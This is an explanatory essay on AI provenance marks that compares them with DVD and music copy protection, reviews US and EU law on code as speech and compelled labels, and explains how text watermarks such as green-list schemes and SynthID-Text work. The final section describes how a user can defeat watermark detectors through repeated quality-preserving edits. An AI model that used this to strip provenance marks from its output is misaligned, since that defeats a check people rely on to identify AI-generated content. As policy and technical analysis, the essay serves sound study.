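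In 1999 programmers extracted a key from a software DVD player whose developer had hidden it badly. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that decrypted films protected by CSS, the encryption system used on DVDs. CSS used 40-bit keys, and researchers soon found that a home computer could work out other players' keys too, so disabling the exposed key on new discs would have achieved nothing. The code spread through websites, newsgroups and T-shirts, although American law already banned such tools. Film studios sued a magazine that had published it, and the case raised the question of whether code is speech.

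DVDs nevertheless sold "beyond the wildest expectations of the industry", according to Biddle and colleagues. Buying or renting a disc was easier than copying one, and makers of living-room players followed the licence because they wanted to stay in the business. CSS failed to keep films off the internet, but for years it controlled the features of mainstream players.

### Section 1201 and the ban on tools

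The law that DeCSS fell foul of was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Its section 1201 is an anti-circumvention rule with separate prohibitions for acts and tools:

| | Measure that controls access to a work | Measure that restricts copying |
|---|---|---|
| Circumventing it | Forbidden | Not forbidden by section 1201 |
| Supplying a tool for doing so | Forbidden | Forbidden |

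Congress did not ban the act of circumventing a copy restriction, because some copying is lawful and ordinary copyright law already covers unlawful copying. A tool is illegal if its maker designed it mainly for circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for that purpose.

Permanent exemptions cover activities including law enforcement, encryption research, security testing and making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, but these only let people bypass the protection, not supply tools for doing so. It may therefore be legal for a blind reader to unlock an e-book but illegal for anyone to sell her the software she needs. Anderson complains that companies have used such laws for purposes that have little to do with piracy, such as stopping people from refilling printer cartridges and repairing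 broken devices.

Removing an AI mark probably does not violate section 1201, because the mark neither controls access to a picture nor prevents anyone from copying it. A government that wants to forbid removal needs a separate rule, such as those in China and India.

### The music industry's watermark challenge

The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music and technology companies, wanted portable players to screen the music loaded onto them. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, reconstructs the plan. Each song would carry a watermark, and a player would reject a marked song if someone had compressed it, as people did before sharing music online.

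In September 2000 the SDMI invited the public to attack four candidate watermarks and two other technologies. For each watermark it supplied one song in marked and unmarked versions, and a second song in a marked version only. Entrants had about three weeks to produce a version of the second song that sounded the same but had no detectable mark. They could find out on a website whether they had succeeded. The SDMI did not explain how the watermarks worked, and Craver and colleagues note that a real infringer would have had more information.

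The team, mostly from Princeton and Rice universities, defeated all four watermarks, and the SDMI's website confirmed each success. Some people disputed whether all the altered songs still sounded good enough, but the SDMI's expert listeners accepted the quality for one of the watermarks.

The researchers had turned down the prize money to keep their right to publish. On 9 April 2001 the SDMI's lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, warned them in a letter that disclosure could expose them to "actions under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act", as Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks* reports. They withdrew the paper from a conference in Pittsburgh later that month. In June they and USENIX, an association of computing professionals, sued the record industry's trade association and others for the right to publish. The industry then promised not to sue, and the team presented the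 work in August.

A judge dismissed the lawsuit in November. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) reports that the government and the record industry had by then disavowed using the DMCA against such research. Edward Felten, the Princeton professor who led the team, accepted the assurances but would have preferred an enforceable ruling.

The threat delayed publication by about four months, and other work stayed unpublished. In 2001 the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had found serious flaws in HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a player and a screen, and would not publish them for fear of American law. The DMCA's permanent exemption for encryption research might not have helped the SDMI team, because a watermark is not encryption. The Librarian of Congress added an exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. A ban on tools for removing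 AI marks would need a clear research exemption from the start, because nobody can tell how robust a mark is without trying to remove it.

The SDMI's website also let attackers check their progress. Biddle and colleagues point out that widely available detectors show a user whether he has removed a watermark. The free detectors that the EU and California now require help attackers in the same way.

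### The broadcast flag

The DMCA protected locks but, except for analogue video recorders, did not require manufacturers to build devices that responded to them. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, tried to impose such a requirement for digital television. Broadcasters could add a short code, the broadcast flag, to a programme. Televisions, computers and other receivers made from 1 July 2005 would have to recognise the flag and prevent their owners from redistributing the programme indiscriminately, especially over the internet.

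Broadcasters did not encrypt the signal, so older receivers would have ignored the flag. Welborn (2005), in *Copyright Protection of Digital Television*, explains that manufacturers had to make circumvention difficult for "an ordinary user using generally available tools or equipment". That standard is much lower, and more achievable, than California's requirement that AI marks be "extraordinarily difficult" to remove.

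Studios and broadcasters argued that without protection the best programmes would move to pay-TV. The FCC accepted this argument, although it conceded that mass redistribution was not imminent. According to Welborn, an hour of high-definition television then took 10 to 15 hours to download. She also describes lawful uses the rule could have blocked, such as a student emailing herself a project containing a clip.

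Libraries and consumer groups challenged the rule. One librarian testified that her university put short clips from a Spanish-language programme online for a distance-learning course. On 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline, a federal appeals court struck the rule down. According to the opinion in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (FindLaw), Congress had given the FCC power over receivers only while they were receiving a broadcast, and the flag had no effect until afterwards.

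The judges did not decide whether the rule was reasonable or conflicted with copyright law. Their ruling therefore does not prevent a legislature from requiring detectors itself, as California has done for large online platforms. The flag never took effect, so the case provides no evidence about whether it would have reduced piracy.

### Cinavia and the compulsory detector

Cinavia, an inaudible watermark in film soundtracks, is the closest match to a mandated AI detector. Its developer, Verance, had also been involved in the SDMI challenge. *Workflows for Embedding Content Protection Watermarks in Theatrical Soundtracks* explains that cinemas use forensic watermarks to trace leaks, whereas a Blu-ray player that detects Cinavia stops an unauthorised copy from playing.

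Blu-ray manufacturers must build Cinavia detection into their players under the licence for AACS, the encryption system they need to play protected discs. The licensing body, AACS LA, requires detection in every player model submitted for approval after 1 February 2012. The general licence terms normally give a manufacturer 30 days to correct a breach or stop shipping the product (AACS LA, 2022). If a manufacturer repeatedly releases non-compliant products, AACS LA can end the licence without giving it another chance to correct the breach.

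The Cinavia watermark performed well in a small test. In *Cinavia DRM*, Ganesh T S (2012) played copies of films on a PlayStation 3, which had the detector. The console muted two compressed copies of Blu-ray films, one within a minute and the other after more than 20 minutes. It stopped playing a third copy, filmed from a cinema screen, within seconds, even though the sound was noisy and had probably been recorded with a microphone.

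However, people who wanted pirated films could easily avoid the detector by watching on a computer or on a $40 media player without an AACS licence. Ganesh T S concluded that Cinavia worked only against people who unknowingly bought counterfeit discs. It also troubled customers who had copied their own discs to a hard drive. His conclusion is a reviewer's reasoning rather than a measurement, since he had no piracy figures and older players without the detector were still on sale when he wrote.

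The people Cinavia restricted could choose a device that didn't detect it. A detector for AI marks is better placed, because a news editor or a worried parent wants to know where a picture came from and has good reason to use one. A person who posts a fake also has to use the social network where the audience is, even if that network has a detector. But adding the marks is harder with AI. Film studios wanted their soundtracks marked and did it themselves, while a person who makes a deceptive picture can choose a generator that adds no mark.

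### What protection did to sales

Two studies measured what happened to revenue when protection disappeared, and they point in opposite directions.

The four major record labels stopped using DRM on music downloads at different times in the late 2000s. The economist Laurina Zhang (2018), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used these differences to compare albums with and without DRM. Dropping DRM raised digital sales by 10 per cent on average. Sales of less popular albums rose by 30 per cent, while top-selling albums did not benefit. One likely explanation is that easier sharing helped listeners discover obscure music. The result does not mean that copying was harmless, because the same albums were on sale as unprotected CDs, so DRM on the downloads can't have prevented much copying.

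New computer games have no unprotected edition. Many publishers use Denuvo, a system that makes a game's program hard to alter. Hackers can take anything from days to many months to crack it. William Volckmann studied 86 games released with Denuvo on the Steam store between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that games cracked in the first week lost 20 per cent of their revenue, while those cracked after six weeks lost 5 per cent. After twelve weeks the loss was close to zero, because most games earned so little by then. Volckmann suggested that publishers could remove the protection then.

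Volckmann's method depends on games being cracked at more or less random times. The comparison would be misleading if hackers targeted the most popular games first, but heise online's *Games* notes that more expensive and better-rated games were not cracked sooner. Volckmann also had to estimate sales from user reviews and player counts, so the size of the loss is uncertain, though the pattern over time is plausible.

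Temporary protection can be worthwhile if most of the benefit comes early and no unprotected version exists. This could partly apply to open-weight image generators. If a watermark in the weights took skilled people six months to remove, the model would produce marked pictures while it was most competitive, and many users would have moved to a newer model by the time copies without the watermark spread. A watermark added by code that users can delete in minutes gives no such delay. Older unmarked generators also remain available.

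### Section 1202 and marks that only inform

Some marks on copyrighted works provide information without restricting access or copying, such as metadata that names a photographer and the terms of use. Section 1202 of the DMCA protects this "copyright management information". It forbids intentionally removing the information if the person knows, or has reason to know, that this will enable or conceal copyright infringement. It also forbids adding false information to help infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation.

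The condition about infringement makes it hard to challenge software that routinely strips metadata, such as the software social media sites use to resize pictures, under section 1202. In *Stevens v. CoreLogic* (2018), photographers sued a company whose software stripped the metadata from pictures of houses when estate agents uploaded them. A federal appeals court ruled for the company because the photographers had not shown that it knew, or had reason to know, that the missing metadata would lead to infringement.

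Section 1202 is an even worse fit for AI marks. A statement that a particular generator made a picture does not clearly count as copyright management information. American law also recognises no copyright in a picture without a human author, so there may be nothing to infringe. Removing an AI mark to deceive voters is harmful, but the section was not written to cover it.

### Is provenance law a new form of DRM?

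The software engineer Alec Muffett thinks California is repeating the mistake of copy protection. His *Digital Rights Management (DRM) doesn't work* discusses a draft of AB 853 that would have barred large platforms, including messaging services, from stripping provenance data. The encrypted messaging app Signal shrinks pictures before sending them, which breaks the signature on their metadata. To keep a valid record, the app would have to sign each change with a secret key. An open-source app on users' phones cannot easily hide a key from those users, so its developers would face the problem that defeated the makers of DVD players. Muffett would prefer that the makers of authentic material prove its origin and that everyone be free to remove the proof.

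The final law is milder, but the objection about keys still stands because it depends on how signatures work. Anderson makes the same point about DRM, which he considers hard to combine with open-source software unless the device contains trusted hardware or a closed module.

In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, Bob Gleichauf and Dan Geer (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the history of computer security, though they never mention DRM. They argue that breaking a defence often takes fewer resources than building it. An attacker can keep altering a text and rerunning the detector until the mark disappears. If the secret method behind a watermark leaks, people can no longer trust any mark that depends on it. Regulators may be able to press the largest companies into marking, but Gleichauf and Geer see no way to do the same with open-source models.

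A defender of provenance laws can reply that a mark doesn't restrict what people can do with a file. A locked song was worth less to its buyer than an unlocked one, so nearly every customer had some reason to want the lock removed. A marked picture can be opened, printed and shared just like an unmarked one, and most people who make a birthday card with an image generator will never think about the watermark. The darknet paper's second assumption, that users will copy what interests them, is much weaker when few people want an unmarked version.

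This reply is right about most users, but it doesn't apply to people who set out to deceive. Students who hand in a chatbot's essay don't want it marked either, and sellers who use AI product photographs don't want them labelled "AI-generated". Other people don't care about marks but will use generators with the marking removed because they want a tool that is free, private or less likely to refuse requests.

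### Copy protection and the five questions

Copy protection could be enforced through player manufacturers, because every legitimate DVD and Blu-ray player needed keys from a licensing body, and a manufacturer that broke the rules could lose its business. That control did not extend to general-purpose computers, which the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 did not cover and which could run DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Downloaded AI model weights are beyond control in the same way, because their user needs no further key from a licensing body.

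A single break did more damage to copy protection than to tracking dots or export-grade keys, because one unprotected copy of a film was enough for everyone who wanted that film. Removing the mark from one AI picture affects only that picture, but anyone can use a generator whose marking has been removed, just as anyone could use DeCSS to decrypt DVDs.

The studios' customers did not want copy protection, so the studios were left to defend it alone. Provenance marks on AI pictures benefit viewers, newsrooms and photographers. That gives provenance a group of supporters that DRM never had, although the people who must add the marks are not the ones who benefit most.

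Copy protection also needed much less coverage than AI provenance does. A publisher that delays a crack by six weeks earns money even if everyone can get a free copy afterwards, and each person who gives up on copying and pays is a gain whatever other users do. Partial coverage does not work as well for viewers who take the absence of a mark as a sign that content is not AI-generated, because some AI-generated content will also be unmarked.

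Most of the harm from DRM came from blocking lawful use, such as backups, teaching clips and repairs. Provenance marks that only carry information avoid that harm. The damage to research came from laws against breaking the locks, and AI laws can cause the same damage if they ban removal tools without exempting the people who test them.

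## Court rulings on publishing code and compelling labels

The film studios' lawsuit over DeCSS is one of a few American cases on whether publishing a program is speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits laws that restrict or compel speech, and a provenance mandate can do both. Banning the distribution of unmarked generators restricts speech if a generator counts as speech, and requiring a mark compels speech if the mark counts as a statement by the provider.

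Judges first decide whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, they choose how strictly to test the law, and that choice often settles the case because few laws survive strict scrutiny but many survive intermediate scrutiny. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

### Three challenges to the encryption rules

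The engineer Philip Karn wanted to export a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, and a disk with the same code. The State Department allowed the book and refused the disk. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington ruled against him. The judge assumed that the code was speech, but found that the government was regulating what the code could do on a foreigner's computer, not the ideas in it. The rule therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and it did. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over the encryption rules, the appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether Karn was right.

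Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, did better for a time. He objected to having to obtain a licence before publishing the source code of his own encryption method. He won in a Californian district court, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers wrote source code, the form of a program that people can read, to state hypotheses precisely and let colleagues check their work. The panel gave no opinion on object code, the translated form that a computer runs.

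The panel also objected to the licensing procedure. A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts accept only with strict safeguards. The panel found that the export rules lacked these safeguards, according to Internet Library, a website that summarises court decisions. Judge Bright joined the majority but saw merit in the dissent, which described encryption source code as a tool for building something.

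On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew its opinion that source code was protected speech and the export rules were unconstitutional (Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government then relaxed its rules. In April 2000 the court returned the case to the district court without rehearing it, and it ended there in July 2003 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Bernstein therefore never obtained a final appellate ruling. This matters particularly for California, whose federal courts would have had to follow the 1999 opinion if it had stood. Many accounts, including EFF's summary of the case, end with that opinion and omit its withdrawal.

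Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website, lost in an Ohio district court but won on appeal in April 2000. The Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code and that intermediate scrutiny was the right test, but left the lower court to apply that test to the export rules. In LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*, Junger calls his case, rather than Bernstein's, the leading one on programs as speech. But it established only that the government must justify a restriction on source code, which it can often do.

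### Code as a tool

In 2001, the Second Circuit decided *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the lawsuit over the magazine that had published DeCSS. The court accepted that programmers communicate with each other through code, even object code. But it upheld the ban on supplying circumvention tools, holding that the ban applied to DeCSS only for its capacity to make a computer decrypt a film and that this capacity was not speech.

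A newer ruling goes further towards treating code as a tool. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all computer code is protected expression. The Third Circuit rejected this argument on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause wrote that purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use falls outside the First Amendment. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because a score has no purely functional use. An act such as robbing a bank does not become speech just because it can teach others how to do it.

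Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge considers the code's technical nature, how people use it, its purpose, what it conveys and who is communicating with whom. The company lost because its complaint did not explain these factors for its own files. The court did not decide whether a gun file can be speech.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argues that the Third Circuit created a split between appeals courts. The Court showed some interest by requesting a response after New Jersey had waived its right to file one. The state responded on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). As of early December, the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

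### When a state can require a factual statement

American courts use three tests for compelled disclosures. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe them as follows:

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
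| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the rule directly advances, and no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Compelled factual disclosures in commercial speech | A purely factual and uncontroversial statement, reasonably related to the state's interest and not unduly burdensome |

The most lenient test is named after an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to add that fact.

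In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Court made the lenient test harder to meet. California had required licensed pregnancy centres that opposed abortion to post a notice about state services that included abortion. The Court refused to treat a notice on that subject as uncontroversial. It also rejected a second notice, for unlicensed centres, which stated only that the state had not licensed them. Although that statement was true, California had not shown a need for the notice, and its long text, in several languages, could drown out a centre's own message.

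Since then the Ninth Circuit has tended to allow requirements to state plain facts and reject requirements to state judgments, though not consistently. It upheld a notice in phone shops about exposure to radio waves, but blocked a law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A mark that gives a generator's name and a date resembles the disclosures the court has allowed.

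### Labels on satire

A 2024 California law, AB 2839, let anyone who received "materially deceptive" AI election content sue the person who distributed it. Satirists could avoid liability by adding a label. Christopher Kohls, who had made an AI parody of Kamala Harris, challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*, and Judge John Mendez blocked most of it on 2 October 2024.

California's deepfake law required the label to stay on screen for the whole video, in type as large as the video's largest text, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California’s Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional*. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the frame. The judge found that such a label almost certainly "drowns out" the satire. But he thought the spoken disclosure for audio recordings might compel speech without being unduly burdensome, the journalist Ashley Belanger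 reported.

On 29 August 2025 Mendez permanently struck down AB 2839. Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reports that he accepted election integrity as a compelling interest, but found that California had less restrictive ways to protect it and that the law both censored and compelled speech.

A hidden mark avoids much of this criticism because it takes up no room in the picture and does not reveal the joke to viewers. California's provenance law also requires the mark whatever the picture's message, whereas AB 2839 singled out election content that someone judged deceptive. When the state dropped its rule on visible labels this September, it removed the part of the provenance law that most resembled the law Kohls defeated. But Mendez did not rule on hidden marks, and a district judge's decision does not bind other courts.

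The judge struck down a companion law, AB 2655, for a different reason. It required large platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, unless they were labelled. Goldman (2024), in *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, had expected AB 2655 to fail because it shared many of AB 2839's constitutional faults. Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban* reports that the judge instead relied only on Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A website that hosts other people's models could try the same defence.

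### The next test of California's disclosure laws

No reported ruling yet addresses California's provenance law. The closest pending case concerns AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models. But he applied *Central Hudson*, the middle test, because the law, unlike Ohio's, was not aimed at misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he warned xAI might still win as the case develops.

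xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the decision, and the court had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Free-speech organisations are not all on the company's side. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, which litigates for free expression, argues that the public needs the information. Another brief, in *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), asks the court to use the lenient *Zauderer* test. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that a broad ruling for xAI could void other disclosure laws too. A ruling that confined *Zauderer* to misleading advertisements would hurt a marking rule less than most, because the state can argue that unmarked AI pictures mislead people. The picture need not be an advertisement,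 however, so the fit would still be poor.

The federal government could also intervene. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally compel disclosures. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California enacted SB 1000 nine months after the order.

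### Whether model weights are speech

The code cases all concerned programs that people had written. Nobody writes model weights by hand, and nobody can read billions of them as a programmer reads source code. Scholars disagree about how much this matters.

CDT (2024), the civil liberties organisation that had objected to secret printer codes, told the Commerce Department in a comment with Mozilla and others that the First Amendment limits what the department can do about open models. It warned that courts might find that export controls on weights "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Lawfare, a journal of national security law, published a reply arguing that there is no general right to distribute weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also concludes that weights should not receive First Amendment protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily)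 a First Amendment Problem* adds that courts have repeatedly upheld this kind of restriction even for source code, which is far more expressive than weights.

An opposing article in Lawfare argues that laws on language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny. Its argument excludes models built for purposes such as playing Go or folding proteins. Even if a court accepted the argument, it would be of little use against California's marking rule, because that rule covers pictures, sound and video but not text.

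Others consider whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues for full protection, while the law professor Peter Salib argues that output deserves the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. Lyons's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (2026) recounts that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to treat a language model's output as speech at that stage, and that the parties then settled.

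The argument against protection is stronger for ordinary downloads, because most people who download an image generator want pictures and learn nothing from the numbers in the file. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can examine and modify them, much as cryptographers did with source code. Under the Third Circuit's test, the same file might count as speech when one researcher sends it to another and as a tool when an app developer installs it.

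### A ban on hosting unmarked weights

Suppose a university group uploads an image generator, as weights and a short program, to a large hosting platform. The generator adds no mark to its images. California notifies the platform of this in 2027, the platform keeps the generator online, and the state seeks a penalty.

The group first argues that the upload is speech. This argument is stronger for the program, which is source code that other researchers will read, than for the weights. Even if a judge accepts it for both, the state needs only to pass intermediate scrutiny, as in *Junger* and *Corley*. The objection to prior restraint from *Bernstein* doesn't apply directly either, because nobody needs official permission to upload a model, and the penalty falls afterwards on a platform that knew. A cautious platform might still remove lawful models to be safe.

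California will reply that it regulates only what the generator does. This is its best argument about model weights, because the group may still publish its paper, its data and the same model with marking added. But the parallel with *Corley* is imperfect, because DeCSS unlocked a film, which conveys nothing to anyone, while California requires the generator to attach information to a picture. The state can't defend the rule purely as regulation of a machine, because the rule's purpose is to inform viewers.

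So the court would probably decide the case on compelled speech. A company that sells access to a generator has a weak argument, since the mark contains a few facts about its product and does not change how the picture looks. The university group has a stronger argument because it sells nothing, and a judge may doubt that a free research release is commercial speech. If it is not, the court would probably apply strict scrutiny. California made its law more complete by removing the million-user threshold, but this also extended the law to the people with the best grounds to challenge it. An exemption for non-commercial research would make the law easier to defend but would leave some unmarked models online.

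The platform can make this argument only indirectly, because the state tells it to stop distributing a file and does not require it to say anything. Section 230 may be its better defence. The state could answer that the statute protects websites that publish other people's information, not those that distribute defective tools, which would again raise the question of whether weights are speech or a product.

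If the case involved a stripped copy of a commercial generator instead of a research model, the state would have the advantage on every point except Section 230.

### How European law differs

European judges would spend less time on whether weights are speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 11 of the EU's Charter protect expression, but both systems allow restrictions that have a legal basis, a legitimate aim and a proportionate effect. Neither applies a strict test by default when a law makes a company speak. In a 2016 case brought by Philip Morris, the EU's Court of Justice upheld large compulsory health warnings on cigarette packets and a ban on some statements there even if they were true, both much greater impositions than a hidden mark.

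Under the AI Act, someone who publishes an evidently satirical or artistic deepfake must still disclose that it is artificial, but only in a way that does not spoil the work. The full-screen label at issue in Kohls would not meet that condition.

Hosting platforms have less protection in the EU than in the United States under Section 230, because the EU's Digital Services Act removes their immunity if they know of illegal content and leave it up. An EU ban on knowingly hosting unmarked generators would therefore fit existing law quite well. The EU has not adopted one. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act even exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties.

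### Lawful rules and effective rules

A court can uphold a marking rule without finding that it works. Intermediate scrutiny asks whether a law advances its purpose, but judges usually accept a legislature's reasonable prediction that it will, without waiting for results. The studios won *Corley* completely, yet anyone who wanted DeCSS could still find it. Conversely, the government gave up its encryption controls even though no final appeals court ruling ever struck them down.

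## Theory of marks that must survive a hostile user

Whether a marking rule can work depends partly on how strong a signal a text can carry and how much of that signal remains after someone tries to remove it. Both are questions of probability, and text is a good place to study them because a language model writes by making a long series of random choices.

### Green lists and the z-score

A language model produces one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 tokens or more. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a signal in these draws:

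1. The software computes a hash of the previous token and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator divides the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The software draws the next token from the adjusted probabilities and makes new lists for the one after.

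With δ = 2, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the model gave one green token and one red token a 50 per cent chance each, the green one's chance rises to 88 per cent. The reader notices nothing, because either word fits the sentence.

The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates the green list for each position, counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

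z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will use about γT green tokens, so the numerator is the surplus over that number. The denominator is the standard deviation of the count, which measures how much it typically varies by chance.

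In a passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance alone would produce about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. If the detector finds 130, then z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.24. This exceeds the threshold of 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, so the detector flags the passage. Unwatermarked text should exceed that threshold only about three times in 100,000.

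Halving the passage while keeping the same share of green tokens, 65 out of 100, lowers z to 3, which is too low for the detector to flag it. At a fixed share, z grows with the square root of the passage's length, which is one reason the EU's Code of Practice does not call for watermarks in very short texts.

The false-alarm figure is calculated as if each token were a separate coin toss. A human author who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green breaks that assumption, and the text could get a high score. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting a repeated phrase only once.

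### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google marks text from its Gemini chatbot with a different method, SynthID-Text. Anthropic has said that its newer Claude models use a watermark based on the same approach, according to Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*. SynthID-Text doesn't raise the scores of favoured tokens. It draws several candidates and lets them compete. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with a tournament of three rounds:

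1. The software combines the last few tokens (four in their experiments) with a secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary three random bits, one for each round. Each bit is 0 or 1.
3. The software draws eight candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely token can appear several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. In the first round, the one with the higher first bit wins, and ties go to a random winner. The second bit decides the second round and the third bit the last. The overall winner becomes the next token.

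The detector uses the key to compute the bits of every token in a passage, then averages them. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, and marked text averages higher.

A short calculation shows where the signal comes from. Let C be the chance that two separate draws from the model give the same token. When a pair consists of two identical candidates, there is nothing to choose, and the winner's bit is 1 half the time. When the two differ, at least one of them has a 1 in three cases out of four. The winner's average bit in the first round is therefore:

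C × 1/2 + (1 − C) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − C)/4

If the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, C is 0.5 and the average is 0.625. If thousands of tokens are about equally likely, the average approaches 0.75. If one token has a probability of 99 per cent, C is about 0.98 and the average is 0.505, barely above chance.

Dathathri and colleagues usually run 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates for every token. Software can instead apply each round's effect directly to the probabilities. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a token's probability after one round as p(1 + g − r), where p is its probability before the round, g is its bit, and r is the combined probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. For a token that is almost certain, r nearly equals g, so 1 + g − r is about 1 and the probability barely changes.

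*A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026) explains that more rounds make the mark stronger because each one repeats the same kind of push. But each round adds less than the one before, because earlier rounds have used up some of the randomness it needs.

When candidates compete in pairs, the tournament leaves each token's probability unchanged on average over all possible seeds, so the mark should not make an individual answer worse. Google tested this itself on about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses and found that the rates of positive ratings differed by 0.01 per cent.

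### Text that leaves no room for a mark

Both methods depend on the model having more than one plausible next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a line of code that sums a list, which almost any programmer or model would finish the same way after the first few tokens. Similarly, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack". If the likely token has a probability of 99.9 per cent and is red, adding δ = 2 to the green tokens raises their combined probability from 0.1 to only about 0.7 per cent. A much larger δ would force the model to write something wrong.

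Nemecek and colleagues saw this when they generated programs with and without SynthID-Text from the same random starting point. Between 25 and 31 per cent of the samples were identical, character for character, and the detector did little better than chance on code. The EU's exemption for code therefore removes the hardest case from the marking rule, but standard forms, tables and short factual answers have the same weakness.

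Many bills nevertheless demanded a mark in every output. Fábrega and colleagues point out that no watermark could satisfy such a rule literally, and give as examples a request for a single vowel and a request for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*. Better models may make the problem worse. According to Dathathri and colleagues, larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves less randomness to carry a mark.

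### Why no watermark can be permanent

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes weak watermarks from strong ones by how well they resist a user who tries to remove them. A weak watermark survives a stated set of changes, such as replacing a limited number of words. No attacker with realistic computing power can remove a strong watermark without making the content significantly worse.

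They proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can judge quality. Given a prompt and two answers, he can tell whether the second is at least as good as the first.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a long enough series of them leads to a result that no longer depends on the starting point. Mathematicians call this mixing.

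The proof starts from the requirement that a useful detector must rarely flag text by people who don't know the key, so it can recognise only a small share of the good answers to a prompt. An attacker who keeps making small changes, and rejects those that lower the quality, wanders among the good answers. After enough changes, the resulting text depends on how he makes them and not on the marked text he started with or the secret key. The detector then flags his text no more often than other unmarked text. He doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the provider uses.

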